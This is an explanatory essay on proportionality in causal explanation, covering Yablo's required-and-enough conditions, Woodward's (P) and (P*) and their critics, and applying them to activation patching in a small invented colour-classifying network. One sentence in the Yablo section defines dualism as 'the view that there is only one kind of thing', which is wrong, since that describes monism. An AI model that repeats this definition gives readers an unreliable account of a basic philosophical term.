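# Proportionality in causal explanation: Yablo, Woodward, List and Menzies, and causal specificity, applied to neural networks

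## The pigeon, the exclusion problem and a small network

Proportionality requires a causal claim to describe the cause in as much detail as the effect depends on, and no more. Stephen Yablo introduced the idea in a 1992 paper on how mental states can cause actions. James Woodward's *Explanatory autonomy* (2018) treats it as a guide for choosing between explanations that may all be true. Christian List and Peter Menzies build something close to it into their account of what a cause is, and a separate line of work measures in bits how finely a cause controls its effect. These versions give the same answers in easy cases but different ones in harder cases. The differences matter to people who study artificial neural networks, because a precise numerical description of a network's internals and a much coarser description may both be true of the same computation.

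### Sophie and the scarlet target

The standard example is a pigeon called Sophie, whose trainers have taught her to peck at red targets of any shade and at nothing else. They show her a scarlet target and she pecks. We could explain her peck by saying either that the target was red or that it was scarlet.

The target was both, so neither answer misdescribes it. Still, the red answer seems better, and The Brains Blog's *Proportionality*, a post that Woodward wrote in 2021, gives a diagnosis. The scarlet answer leaves out that Sophie would have pecked at other shades of red as well. A listener who heard only that answer, and then had to predict what Sophie would do with a crimson card, could easily get it wrong. One can also err in the other direction. "Because it was some colour or another" is too broad, since Sophie ignores blue. (Whether the scarlet answer is false, or true and merely a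 worse explanation, is a matter on which philosophers disagree.)

Philosophers call the relation between scarlet and red determination. Scarlet, crimson and maroon are determinates of red, which means they are specific ways of being red. Red is a determinable, a general property that a thing can have only by having one of its determinates. A patch that is scarlet all over is therefore red, but it cannot also be crimson all over. Red is itself a determinate of being coloured.

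### If the brain state is enough

Yablo was responding to an argument that seems to show that mental states have no effects. Suppose Jennie wants a peach and eats one. A physiologist could trace the movement of her arm back through muscle fibres and motor neurons to earlier events in her brain without mentioning that she wanted anything. If those brain events were enough to move her arm, her wanting the peach seems to have contributed nothing.

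The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* lays the trouble out as four claims, each plausible by itself, which seem unable to be true together:

- Some events have mental causes.
- Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- The mental causes of behaviour are distinct from its physical causes.
- No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, genuine overdetermination aside.

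The last of these is the exclusion principle, which Jaegwon Kim did most to develop. An effect is overdetermined when two independent processes lead to it, as when a lit match drops into the garbage at the moment lightning strikes the house. Jennie's case does not look like that, because her wanting depends on what her brain is doing. Few philosophers want to treat all action as overdetermined either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) explains, in discussing souls, that two independent processes would then have to converge every time anyone acted, which looks like an intolerable coincidence. So at least one claim on the list has to be rejected. Rejecting the first is a problem because it is hard to hold people responsible for movements that their decisions did not cause.

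The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that the argument applies equally to biology, geology and economics, whose causes also consist of smaller physical events. The same argument can be made about a neural network. If the exact numbers inside the network are enough to produce the output, it is not obvious what we add by saying that the network classified the input as red.

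In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo attacks this version of the exclusion principle: if factors distinct from X causally guarantee an outcome, X is irrelevant to that outcome. He illustrates it with a scene from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*, in which twelve-year-old Douglas Spaulding stands in a cupola at dawn giving orders to the town, and the courthouse clock booms. Had this really happened, the cogwheel and the clapper would have guaranteed the boom without him, so he could take no credit for it. But the physical antecedents of Douglas's finger movement also guarantee that movement, so by the same principle he cannot take credit for pointing.

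Yablo replies with the pigeon, this time trained to peck only at crimson patches. A patch's being crimson is then sufficient for the peck, but nobody would conclude that its being red made no causal difference. Being red is part of being crimson, so the crimson cannot exclude the red as a cause in the way that the cogwheel excludes Douglas. If a mental state stands to the underlying brain state roughly as red stands to crimson, the brain state's sufficiency does not rule out the mental state as a cause.

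In *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, Menzies identifies two observations in Yablo's solution: that determinates do not exclude their determinables from causal influence, and that mental properties relate to neural ones as determinables relate to determinates, or at least analogously. The analogy has drawn heavy criticism. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that determinates of the same determinable must be incompatible with each other, that no property can be a determinate of more than one determinable, and that the relation between mind and brain meets neither condition. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) constructs a different account of determination and also concludes that the solution fails. If these critics are right, their objections undermine Yablo's theory of mind but not his point about red and crimson, which is all that proportionality needs as a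 starting point.

If crimson does not exclude red, then red may be a cause, but it does not follow that red is ever the better candidate. Yablo therefore adds the condition that a cause should be both required by its effect and enough for it.

### Woodward's minimal test

We need a test for whether something is a cause before we can ask which cause is best. Woodward's test uses variables and interventions. A variable is anything that can take different values. For example, RED can take the values "red" and "not red", and PECK the values "peck" and "no peck". An intervention sets one variable from outside, and everything else changes only as a result. Swapping the scarlet card for a blue one is an intervention on the card's colour. Waiting until dusk, when every card looks grey, doesn't count as one, because Sophie is also half asleep by then and any change in her pecking might come from sleepiness.

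The test then runs as follows. X causes Y, in given background circumstances, if and only if

- X has two different values, x₁ and x₂, and Y has two different values, y₁ and y₂; and
- there is some intervention which, by changing X from x₁ to x₂, would change Y from y₁ to y₂.

RED passes the test, since replacing a red card with one that is not red stops the pecking. SCARLET, with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet", also passes, since replacing a scarlet card with a blue one stops the pecking. Replacing it with a crimson card would not, but the test requires only that some intervention make a difference.

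Woodward considers an obvious repair, a stricter test on which there must be two values of X such that all interventions changing X from one to the other change Y in the same way. SCARLET fails this test because some ways of making the card not scarlet stop the pecking and others don't. He sees no clear sense in which either test is more correct. The stricter one seems to make many ordinarily accepted causal claims false, but "make the card not scarlet" is an ambiguous instruction, and one might think that a claim resting on it ought to be false. He mostly works with the weaker test and says that the choice makes little difference to his argument.

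In any case the stricter test does not do the job. The philosopher Franklin-Hall has described a variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan. Every change from scarlet to cyan stops Sophie pecking, so this variable passes both tests. Yet someone who learns only that Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan knows much less about her than someone who learns that she pecks at red. Tests for being a cause let through too many descriptions, and some further standard has to rank them. (Woodward's own is that an explanation should exhibit the full pattern of dependence.)

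We can rank explanations only after stating the explanandum, which is the effect in question together with the alternatives we contrast it with. In Sophie's case, the explanandum is that she pecked rather than not. Suppose instead that she pecks harder the brighter the red, and somebody wants to know why she pecked as hard as she did. Then "because it was scarlet" may be the right answer, while "because it was red" leaves out how bright the red was. Woodward accepts that the choice of explanandum partly reflects the investigator's interests, and thinks that no theory of explanation can avoid this. But once someone has fixed the question, facts about the pigeon determine how well each answer explains the effect.

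### Activations and patching

An artificial neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many small calculations, each done by a unit. In a simple network, a unit takes in numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight that was adjusted during training, adds up the products and usually applies a simple function to the sum. The resulting number is the unit's activation for that input. The output is the network's final result, such as a label for a picture or a prediction of the next word. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

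A researcher who has the network on her own machine can read any activation, replace it with another number and let the rest of the calculation run from there. Neuroscientists can intervene on brains with drugs, gene knockouts and light-sensitive channels, but none of these gives them nearly as much control. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, therefore apply Woodward's notion of an intervention to networks more or less as it stands.

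They also explain why reading a network's activations is not enough to show what produces its output. If block letters were thrown into a pond, someone with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond does anything with the word. Similarly, a researcher may decode a property of the input from a network's activations even though the property plays no part in producing the output. To find out whether it does, she has to change something in the network. The simplest change is ablation, which means disabling a unit or group of units and measuring the effect on the network's performance.

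Patching gives finer control. Millière and Buckner describe it in three steps, with a language model as the example:

1. Run the network on "The capital of France is", to which it gives the output "Paris", and store the activations.
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is", to which it gives "Berlin".
3. Run the Germany prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the stored one from the France run.

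If the output now shifts towards "Paris", the chosen component carries information that helps produce the answer. Researchers also call the method causal tracing or interchange intervention, though they use the terms slightly differently.

In large networks, the right place to patch is rarely a single unit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts how early work on image classifiers suggested that individual units might encode attributes such as red, but later evidence showed single units becoming active for unrelated properties of the input. Many researchers now look for patterns across many units instead. Williams and colleagues add that there is probably no one correct way to divide a network into parts, and that the useful level of description depends on what the researcher is trying to explain or control. This is another case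 of relativity to an explanandum, and researchers routinely have to choose a level in practice.

### The colour network

A very small invented network avoids most of these complications. Its one input is always one of eight colours, and its one hidden unit has activation h. The output is "peck" when h is above 0 and "no peck" otherwise.

| Input | h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| scarlet | 4 | peck |
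| crimson | 3 | peck |
| maroon | 2 | peck |
| vermilion | 1 | peck |
| yellow | −1 | no peck |
| green | −2 | no peck |
| blue | −3 | no peck |
| cyan | −4 | no peck |

The network receives scarlet as input, and we want to explain why it outputs "peck" rather than "no peck". Four variables are candidates for explaining this. All four concern the hidden unit, because that is where we patch, but they have colour names to show the parallel with Sophie.

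| Variable | Its values | Value when the input is scarlet | Minimal test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXACT | the eight values of h | 4 | passes | passes |
| RED | h above 0, h not above 0 | above 0 | passes | passes |
| SCARLET | h = 4, h not 4 | 4 | passes | fails |
| SCARLET/CYAN | h = 4, h = −4 | 4 | passes | passes |

One can check these verdicts by patching. Replacing h = 4 in a run on scarlet with h = −3 from a run on blue changes the output to "no peck". This shows that h affects the output, but it doesn't favor any one of EXACT, RED and SCARLET, because the patch changes all three. Patching in h = 3 from a run on crimson is more informative, because EXACT and SCARLET change while RED stays the same and the output is still "peck". (SCARLET/CYAN has no value when h is 3.) Of the seven other values one could patch into the scarlet run, three leave the output unchanged and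 four change it.

The network also has a counterpart to the pond. The value of h identifies the exact shade of the input, but the output depends only on whether h is above or below 0.

The exclusion problem also arises in the network. The fact that h is 4 guarantees the output "peck", so one might ask what is left for the fact that h is above 0 to explain. But being 4 is one way of being above 0, just as being scarlet is one way of being red. We can compare these two candidate causes without first settling how minds relate to brains.

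One more variable, COLOURED, represents the answer that was too broad for Sophie. Its values are "some colour or other" and "blank", and it needs an extra input, a blank card, for which h is 0 and the output is "no peck". COLOURED passes the minimal test, because replacing a scarlet card with a blank one changes the output. It fails the stricter test, because replacing a blank card with a coloured one changes the output for only four of the eight colours. The blank card is used only with COLOURED, and any probabilities assigned to the inputs cover only the eight colours.

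## Yablo: causes that are required and enough

Yablo's theory is about events. He asks whether the target's being red or its being scarlet caused the peck, while Woodward asks whether a variable such as RED makes a difference to the pecking. In another of Yablo's examples, Socrates dies after guzzling hemlock. The drinking and the guzzling happened at the same place and time, but Yablo treats them as two events because the drinking could have occurred without the guzzling, if Socrates had sipped. We can therefore ask which of them killed him.

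### The sloppy drinker

In *Mental Causation* (1992), Yablo puts four conditions on a cause:

- Contingency: if the cause had not occurred, the effect would not have occurred either.
- Adequacy: if the cause had not occurred, then if it had, the effect would have occurred as well.
- Being required: if any less specific version of the cause had occurred without the cause itself, the effect would not have occurred.
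- Being enough: no more specific version of the cause was required for the effect.

Contingency and adequacy belong to an older tradition that explains causation by what would have happened otherwise. Adequacy has its strange wording because, on the usual reading of such sentences, a simpler version would be true of any two events that both happened. Socrates drank and died, so "if he had drunk, he would have died" is true. If he also sneezed that evening, "if he had sneezed, he would have died" is true for the same reason. So Yablo has us first imagine Socrates in his cell not drinking, and then ask what would happen if he drank. He would die, but a sneeze added in the same way would not harm him.

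Contingency normally rules out the guzzling as a cause of Socrates' death, because if he had not guzzled the hemlock, he would have sipped it and died anyway. But suppose he is a sloppy drinker who cannot drink without guzzling. If he had not guzzled, he would not have drunk at all, and he would have lived. His death is now contingent on the guzzling, and the guzzling is also adequate for it, so we can't use these two conditions to distinguish the guzzling from the drinking. That seems wrong, because the poison is the same as before, and his inability to sip should not turn the guzzling into a cause of death.

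Yablo's condition that a cause be required correctly rules out the guzzling. To apply it, we imagine this Socrates drinking without guzzling, even though he would have needed better manners to do so. He would still have died, so the guzzling was not required. Contingency did not rule out the guzzling because, when we imagined him not guzzling, we also removed the drinking, which the new condition keeps in place.

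The drinking is also enough, since his death did not depend on his drinking in any more particular way. Yablo's conditions don't always favour the less detailed description, because some causes are too unspecific to be enough. Harbecke (2013), in *Mental Causation and the New Compatibilism*, distinguishes the blocking of a valve from its sudden blocking, partly because the two may have different effects. Suppose a boiler exploded because its valve blocked suddenly, but its operators would have noticed a gradual blockage and shut the boiler down in time to prevent the explosion. The blocking was then not enough for the explosion, and the sudden blocking is the better candidate.

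### Parts and wholes

In his 2001 paper, Yablo combines "required" and "enough" in a single principle, which relies on an unusual sense of "part". He calls a part extensive if it takes up some of the space or time that the whole takes up, as a hand does in a body or the Battle of the Bulge does in the Second World War. He also recognises intensive parts, which are weaker than their wholes rather than smaller. For example, Socrates' drinking is an intensive part of his guzzling, and someone's driving home is one of her speeding home.

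On this usage, being red is part of being scarlet, even though scarlet things are only some of the red things. Yablo is comparing what it takes for each to occur, and being scarlet requires everything that being red requires, plus something more.

He then defines screening off. One candidate cause x screens off another candidate y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. The principle is that c causes e only if

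1. no part of c screens c off from e, and
2. c screens off everything of which it is a part.

Condition 1 is the earlier "required" condition, and condition 2 is the earlier "enough" condition. Socrates' drinking the hemlock screens off his guzzling it, because he would still have died if he had drunk it without guzzling. The guzzling therefore fails condition 1, while this comparison does not rule out the drinking as the cause.

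Yablo designed the principle for cases like pain. Someone is in pain and winces, and a certain brain state underlies the pain. If he would still have winced with the same pain but a somewhat different underlying brain state, the pain screens off the brain state and is the better candidate for the cause. Yablo claims this advantage for pain only to the extent that the person's nervous system works this way. If even the slightest change in the brain state would have prevented the wince, the pain would not have been enough to cause it.

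The principle may look inconsistent with what Yablo says about the pigeon that pecks only at crimson. He uses that pigeon to show that the crimson does not make the red irrelevant. Yet a patch that was red but not crimson would have got no peck, so being red is not enough, and by condition 2 it did not cause the peck. His 1992 paper removes the inconsistency by separating causal relevance from being the cause. A determinable and its determinate can both be relevant to an effect, and even both be sufficient for it, without competing. They do compete for the role of cause, and the more proportional one gets it. (Whether a candidate that loses really fails to be a cause, as the words "only if" imply, is a separate dispute.)

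### Why only parts and wholes compete

Condition 1 only stops a cause c from being screened off by its own parts, but being screened off by any other event seems just as bad for c. Yablo considers a stronger condition that covers other events too, because of a second threat to mental causes, which comes from Hilary Putnam's work on meaning. On an imaginary distant planet, the drinkable liquid in the lakes looks like water but is a different substance, "twater". A person there who is exactly like you on the inside wants twater, while you want water, and you both reach for the glass. It seems that your desire for water did not matter, and that you reached only because of the inner state you share with your twin.

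Yablo replies that this inner state need not be part of the desire. Some desires are "thick", meaning that stripping away their relation to the outside world leaves a complete inner state that would have produced the same movement. Proportionality may well count against thick desires. A "thin" desire has no such inner state as a part, so nothing within it screens it off. Ruling out thin desires would require a much stronger principle, which Yablo calls superproportionality. It says that c causes e only if no other candidate screens c off and c screens off every other candidate.

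Yablo rejects superproportionality as absurdly demanding. His first reason adapts an argument that Bertrand Russell made against the notion of cause itself. A cause produces a later effect through an intermediate event. Given the intermediate event, it makes no difference whether the original cause occurred, and without the intermediate event the original cause would not have produced the effect. The intermediate event therefore screens off the cause, but the cause does not screen off the intermediate event. The same argument applies to the intermediate event and whatever comes after it, so superproportionality would imply that no cause ever precedes its effect.

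In the colour network, the input's being red leads to h being above 0, which leads to the output "peck". If we patch h = 4 into a run on blue, the output is "peck" although the input is not red. If we patch h = −3 into a run on scarlet, the output is "no peck" although the input is red. So h being above 0 screens off the input's being red, but not the other way round. Under superproportionality, the card's colour would therefore not be a cause of the output. In a deep network whose connections never skip a layer, each layer would screen off the one before it, and only the last layer before the output could cause it. Ordinary proportionality does not have this consequence, because a card's colour and an activation are separate, and neither is part of the other.

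Yablo's other reason is a rough calculation. Take n events that happen together, each a candidate for causing e, and suppose that any one of them is as likely as not to screen off any other. To survive a given rival, a candidate has to screen the rival off (a chance of 1/2) and avoid being screened off itself (again 1/2), which makes 1/4. It faces n − 1 rivals, so it survives them all with probability (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹. If we treat the fates of the candidates as independent, the probability that all of them fail is

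(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ.

Yablo admits in a note that the candidates are not quite independent. Two candidates cannot both survive, since each would have to screen off the other without being screened off. The probability that one survives is therefore the sum of their individual chances, and the exact probability that all fail is 1 − n(1/4)ⁿ⁻¹, though the correction makes little difference.

| Number of candidates | All fail, by Yablo's formula | All fail, with the correction |
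|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 82% | 81% |
| 4 | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 98% | 98% |

The assumption of even odds is arbitrary, but it gives a candidate its best chance of surviving a rival. If the chance of screening off a rival is p, the chance of surviving that rival is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, when p = 1/2. A more serious limitation is that investigators do not pick candidate causes at random. Yablo grants that an event would survive every rival if it occurred in exactly the possible situations where the effect occurs. But the right rival could rule out any other candidate, so superproportionality comes close to requiring that a cause be strictly necessary and sufficient for its effect.

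Ordinary proportionality is much less strict. When one candidate is part of another, the whole fails if the part screens it off, and otherwise the part fails, so the two can never eliminate each other. Yablo notes that a pool must have at least four candidates before all of them can be eliminated, and that even then this will be rare.

Yablo had already rejected superproportionality a year earlier in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, using Russell's argument without the percentages. Both papers also describe cases where a cause defined partly by things outside the head seems to fit the effect better than anything inside it. One is Quine's example of a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto that roof. Very many brain states would have counted as wanting this, and no manageable anatomical description covers them all. Their relation to the roof unites them. In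 another case, someone wins a game show because his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. He believes that salty snacks make people thirsty, but he would still have won if the questions had been different, so no particular belief was required.

### Is a brain state a way of having a mental state?

The discussion of pain so far assumes that a mental state is part of the brain state underlying it. On the usual reading, as Harbecke reconstructs it, Yablo argues from the premises that determinables do not compete with their determinates and that mental properties are determinables of the physical properties underlying them.

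Critics have attacked both premises, the second more often. Besides the two conditions already mentioned, *Crimson brain, red mind* requires determinables and determinates to fall under the same series of ever narrower categories, and argues that mind and brain fail this condition too. *Determination and mental causation* argues that mental and physical properties fail the requirements for determination on two common views of the mental: that each mental event is identical to some physical event, and that mental states are dispositions to behave.

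Determinates must exclude each other, as two shades of red do. Harbecke gives an example in which brain states would not meet this condition. A person could apparently be in two brain states at once, each of which would have been enough for the same mental state.

Not every philosopher accepts this conclusion. According to *Can determinable properties earn their keep?*, Sydney Shoemaker holds that realized properties, such as mental ones, are always determinables of the properties that realize them. Harbecke agrees with the critics that mind and brain do not meet the traditional requirements for determination, but he thinks Yablo never relied on those requirements. Traditional determination was partly a relation between concepts, and Yablo discards that part because concepts do not matter to causation. Suppose a liquid is at 95° Celsius and has a complete microphysical arrangement, K. Anything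 with arrangement K is at 95°, though not everything at 95° has arrangement K. Nobody could discover this by analysing the concept of temperature. Yablo still counts K as a determinate of being at 95°, since having K is one specific way of being at that temperature.

Yablo extends determination from properties to events through their essences. An event's essence is the set of properties without which it could not have been the event it was. In both *Mental Causation* and *Cause and Essence* (1992), one event determines another if its essence contains everything in the other's essence and something more. In Harbecke's example, the Rosetta Stone could not have existed without providing the key to hieroglyphic writing. The "Rosetta Granite" is defined as a thing just like the Stone, except that it could have existed without doing that. The Stone's essence therefore contains more than the Granite's,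 just as the essence of a guzzling contains more than that of a drinking. Harbecke regards the later term "intensive part" as another name for this relation.

Screening off requires only the looser relation, in which the brain event cannot occur without the mental event, but the mental event can occur without that particular brain event. It does not depend on whether two brain states exclude each other or belong under one heading. So the objections count against the comparison with colours, but not against the proportionality principle.

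Some critics also object that the pigeon example shows only that we can explain a peck by citing red, while the more specific property causes it. Harbecke replies that their argument concerns properties and Yablo's theory concerns events, so they would need a further argument to apply it to his theory. This reply does not show that the coarser event causes anything. Harbecke himself objects that existing theories of this kind, including Yablo's, collapse into dualism, the view that there is only one kind of thing, or an unsatisfactory neutrality between the two when we ask what the essences consist of. He proposes a possible way out. Menzies concludes that Yablo's observations about determinables have less force than Yablo thought, but that they point towards an account on which causes and effects always involve a contrast with some alternative.

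### One activation vector, many features

The dispute has a close counterpart in neural networks. Researchers often describe the state of a group of units by an activation vector, the list of those units' activations on a given input. Suppose we added a second hidden unit to the colour network, with an activation above 0 for round patches. A scarlet circle might then produce the vector (4, 2). This vector realizes two unrelated features, being red and being round.

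Scarlet falls under both red and coloured, but red is itself a way of being coloured, so the two lie on a single line from general to specific. The vector falls under red and round, which do not lie on one line. If a property can be a determinate of only one line of determinables, then the vector is not a determinate of red, and Yablo's critics would be right about networks too. The point is stronger for real networks, because their vectors are much longer and carry many more features.

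The vector does meet the condition that determinates exclude each other, because the same two units cannot have the activations (4, 2) and (3, 2) at once. But a larger network might represent red in two separate groups of units during the same run, and the states of those groups would not exclude each other. This corresponds to a person being in two brain states at once.

Yablo's looser relation covers all these cases, because he counts the conjuncts of a conjunction among its intensive parts, and one conjunction can have many. In his example, a pigeon is trained to peck at patches that are red and round. Being red is one part of what the patch is like, and being round is another. In the same way, the first activation's being above 0 is part of the vector's being (4, 2). If the output depends only on colour, we can change the second activation however we like and the output stays "peck",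 so the vector as a whole was not required. But because the relation is so loose, anything that follows from the vector counts as a part of it, including conditions that nobody would think to name, such as the first activation's being either 4 or −1.

### Which patches test which condition

In the original colour network, with scarlet as the input, we compare three events: h being 4, h being above 0, and the input being some colour. Each event after the first is part of the one before it. (The third is strictly a fact about the input, but within the eight colours it amounts to h having one of its eight values.) To test a part against its whole, we use a patch to remove the whole while keeping the part, and look at the output.

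| What stays the same | What the patch removes | Values to patch in | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h is above 0 | h is 4 | 3, 2, 1 | peck | Being above 0 is enough, and being 4 is not required |
| h has one of its eight values | h is above 0 | −1, −2, −3, −4 | no peck | Being some colour is not enough, and being above 0 is required |

Each patch tests both members of the pair, because if the more specific one is not required, the less specific one is enough. RED screens off SCARLET, because with the patch from crimson h is 3 and the output is still "peck". COLOURED does not screen off RED, since no patch from yellow, green, blue or cyan produces "peck".

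An experimenter who patches in only values of h from blue or cyan inputs will learn that the output is contingent on some feature of h, but not which feature. These patches remove the coarse condition and the fine detail together, just as the sloppy Socrates gave up drinking when he gave up guzzling. Suppose the network only ever received scarlet or cyan inputs. If the input had not been scarlet, it would have been cyan and the network would not have pecked, so the output would be contingent on h being exactly 4. But the network would still peck if the experimenter patched in h = 3, which would show that 4 was not required, even though no input ever produced a 3.

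The same holds for the language model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Patching in an activation from the Germany prompt changes both the country and every finer detail of how the network represents it. To test whether the exact activation was required, a researcher can patch into the France run an activation from a differently worded prompt about France. If the output is still "Paris", the exact activation was not required. One such patch does not show that the reference to France was enough, because that claim covers every more specific way the network might have represented France.

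Different patches can also give different results. Suppose we compare COLOURED directly with SCARLET and leave out RED. The input can be coloured without being scarlet in seven ways, three of which produce a peck. Yablo's definition depends on what would have happened had the input been coloured but not scarlet, which usually means in the most similar situation. If the input in that situation is crimson, COLOURED screens off SCARLET and is the better candidate for the cause. COLOURED is ruled out only when we include RED in the comparison.

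Once RED is among the candidates, adding others doesn't change the result. There are 128 groups of h's eight values that include 4, from "h is exactly 4" up to "h has any of its values", and each gives a condition that the scarlet input meets. Of these conditions, only h being above 0 satisfies both halves of Yablo's principle. If a condition leaves out some values above 0, we can weaken it by adding them. The weaker condition screens off the original, because the added values all produce a peck. If a condition includes every value above 0 and some value below 0, it does not screen off h being above 0, because the extra values produce no peck. This reasoning depends on treating even the oddest groupings as genuine candidates, which causes trouble once a pigeon pecks at worms as well as at red things.

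However, Yablo's principle cannot separate three of the four candidate variables. When the input is scarlet, EXACT, SCARLET and SCARLET/CYAN all pick out the same event, h being 4. They differ only in the other values h might have had, but Yablo's principle compares events that actually occurred.

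## Woodward: exhibiting the full pattern of dependence

Woodward applies proportionality to variables, so the values that h could have had but didn't can count for or against a candidate. EXACT contrasts 4 with seven other numbers, SCARLET contrasts it with everything else grouped together, and SCARLET/CYAN contrasts it only with −4. For Woodward, a causal claim describes how the effect varies across such alternatives, and we can judge the claim by how much of that variation it describes correctly.

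### The 2010 condition

Woodward took up Yablo's idea in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008), a paper that deals with the exclusion argument, and in 2010 he published a definition labelled (P). It describes an ideal that a causal claim can approach more or less closely. The claim should

- (a) give accurate information about the conditions under which each possible state of the effect will occur, and
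- (b) give only that information, so that the cause has no alternative states that make no difference to the effect.

Unlike Yablo's principle, (P) applies to variables with any number of values, and one candidate need not be a more specific version of another.

In the colour network, RED meets both clauses, but so does SCARLET/CYAN, which we want to exclude. The other candidates fail. COLOURED fails (a) because "some colour or other" leaves open whether the output is "peck", and SCARLET fails (a) because "not scarlet" covers both crimson and blue. EXACT meets (a) but fails (b), since changing h from 4 to 3 does not change the output. SCARLET/CYAN passes because the output is "peck" for scarlet but not for cyan, and the variable has no third value that could violate either clause.

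Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, takes (P) to require a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect. She shows how to build a very detailed variable that meets this requirement. One value is the exact state that came before the effect, the other is an exact state that would have led to a different outcome, and all other states are left out. If a pigeon pecks whenever a mass of at least 20 grams sits on its back, and the actual mass is 30 grams, then "it was 30 grams rather than 10" satisfies (P) just as well as "it was at least 20 grams rather than less". The method works for any effect that depends on something an intervention could change, so (P) gives no general reason to prefer the coarser description.

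Franklin-Hall chose cyan as the contrast, rather than "not scarlet", to give the detailed explanation a fair chance. With "not scarlet" as the contrast, that explanation would seem to imply something false about crimson, and RED would be preferred too easily.

SCARLET/CYAN is EXACT with six of its eight values deleted, yet EXACT fails (P) and SCARLET/CYAN passes. An investigator could therefore satisfy (P) by discarding information. To prevent this, we could also require the cause's values to cover all the possibilities, which Franklin-Hall calls exhaustivity, but she argues that the amended condition would favour causes that lump together every possible way of getting a peck.

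A second counterexample, which Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober published in 2012, does not depend on missing values. Suppose Y depends on X through a function that gives Y = 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. One such function is

Y = (X − 3)(X − 22) + 6.

Shapiro and Sober criticized a version of proportionality on which a cause must include no more than was necessary to bring about the effect. If X is 3 and Y is 6, but Y would also have been 6 had X been 22, this version implies that "X = 3 caused Y = 6" is false. Shapiro and Sober found that implausible, and Woodward agrees with them in his post for The Brains Blog.

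The example is also a problem for (P). Under clause (b), it is a fault whenever two values of the cause lead to the same value of the effect, but many perfectly good functions have this feature. A plant may grow equally badly with too little water and with too much, and it would be odd to fault an account of its growth for reporting this correctly.

### False dependence and omitted dependence

Woodward accepted in 2018 that (P) was inadequate. He distinguished two ways a causal claim can be deficient. It can assert a dependence that does not exist, which he calls falsity, or fail to represent one that does, which he calls omission. In Sophie's case, "because it was some colour or other" is an example of falsity, and "because it was scarlet" is an example of omission. Woodward's ordinary requirements on causation already rule out falsity, so proportionality mainly adds the objection to omission.

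A causal diagram can also omit a dependence when its variables are well chosen. Smoking causes both lung cancer and yellow fingers. A diagram with an arrow from smoking to yellow fingers that leaves out cancer omits a dependence, while one with an arrow from yellow fingers to cancer invents one. Woodward reserves "proportionality" for faults that come from choosing the wrong variables, but he admits this is a little arbitrary, since the underlying defect is the same.

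Woodward replaces (P) with (P*), a rule for choosing between causal claims about the same effect that all pass the minimal test. Under (P*), other things being equal, we should prefer the claim that most fully exhibits the pattern of dependence that actually holds.

Under (P*), the scarlet-or-cyan variable is now worse than RED, because RED also covers the other reds that get a peck and the other colours that don't. (P*) has to be comparative to identify this omission, because the scarlet-or-cyan claim completely describes how pecking depends on the two values it includes.

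Shapiro and Sober's function poses no problem for (P*) either. Stating the function tells us everything about how Y depends on X, including that X = 3 and X = 22 produce the same value of Y. (P*) allows different causes to have the same effect. When the relationship is deterministic, it requires each possible value of the effect to correspond to at least one value of the cause, because otherwise the claim would leave part of the effect unexplained.

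The table compares the two conditions for the colour network. The second column gives the number of colours, out of eight, whose output we could predict from the claim.

| Variable | Colours covered | Under (P) | Under (P*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXACT | 8 | fails (b) | nothing omitted |
| RED | 8 | passes | nothing omitted |
| SCARLET | 1 | fails (a) | omits the other seven |
| SCARLET/CYAN | 2 | passes | omits the other six |
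| COLOURED | 0 | fails (a) | implies a false dependence |

The count is only a rough guide, because (P*) includes no numerical measure of how much a claim omits. (P*) does allow claims to satisfy it to different degrees, and Woodward keeps this feature in Chapter 8 of his 2021 book *Causation with a Human Face*. He describes a claim's better fit there as a defeasible reason for preferring it, one that other considerations can outweigh.

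### Why EXACT ties with RED

The first two rows of the table show that RED and EXACT tie under (P*), provided that whoever uses EXACT also states which values of h lead to "peck". Woodward's own example is a colour variable with a separate value for every shade, together with a function that maps all the reds to "peck" and everything else to "no peck". This description may be uneconomical because the variable draws needless distinctions, but with the function included it describes the dependence accurately and completely.

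Kinney and Lombrozo (2021), in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, illustrate the change with a light bulb controlled by either an ordinary switch or a dial with ten positions, five that turn the bulb on and five that turn it off. The dial was a worse choice of variable than the switch under the 2010 definition, but both are fully proportional under the later one. Kinney and Lombrozo think the revision was correct.

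Hitchcock (2021), in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, goes further and argues for the finer variable. He hangs a 32-pound picture on a hook that can hold 20 pounds, and it falls. Yablo's principle favours "it weighed more than 20 pounds" over "it weighed 32 pounds". Hitchcock thinks this preference depends on asking one phrase to do two jobs, namely to report what happened and to convey how the effect depends on the cause. We can separate them:

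- The picture weighed 32 pounds.
- Pictures fall from this hook if they weigh more than 20 pounds, and otherwise stay up.
- So the picture fell.

Nothing is missing here, although the first line gives the exact weight. Hitchcock also points out that he can use the weight in pounds to work out what the picture will cost to ship, whether he can lift it and whether a 40-pound hook would be enough. A variable that records only whether the weight exceeds 20 pounds has little use beyond this hook.

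Woodward concedes nearly all of this. When one cause has several effects, each may need a different amount of detail about the cause, and a model that covers them all may have to use the most detailed description. He suggests applying proportionality to whole families of variables rather than to one cause and one effect at a time. But he insists that we don't have to give more detail than proportionality requires. If the effect is only whether the picture falls, we can say that it weighed more than 20 pounds without giving the exact weight.

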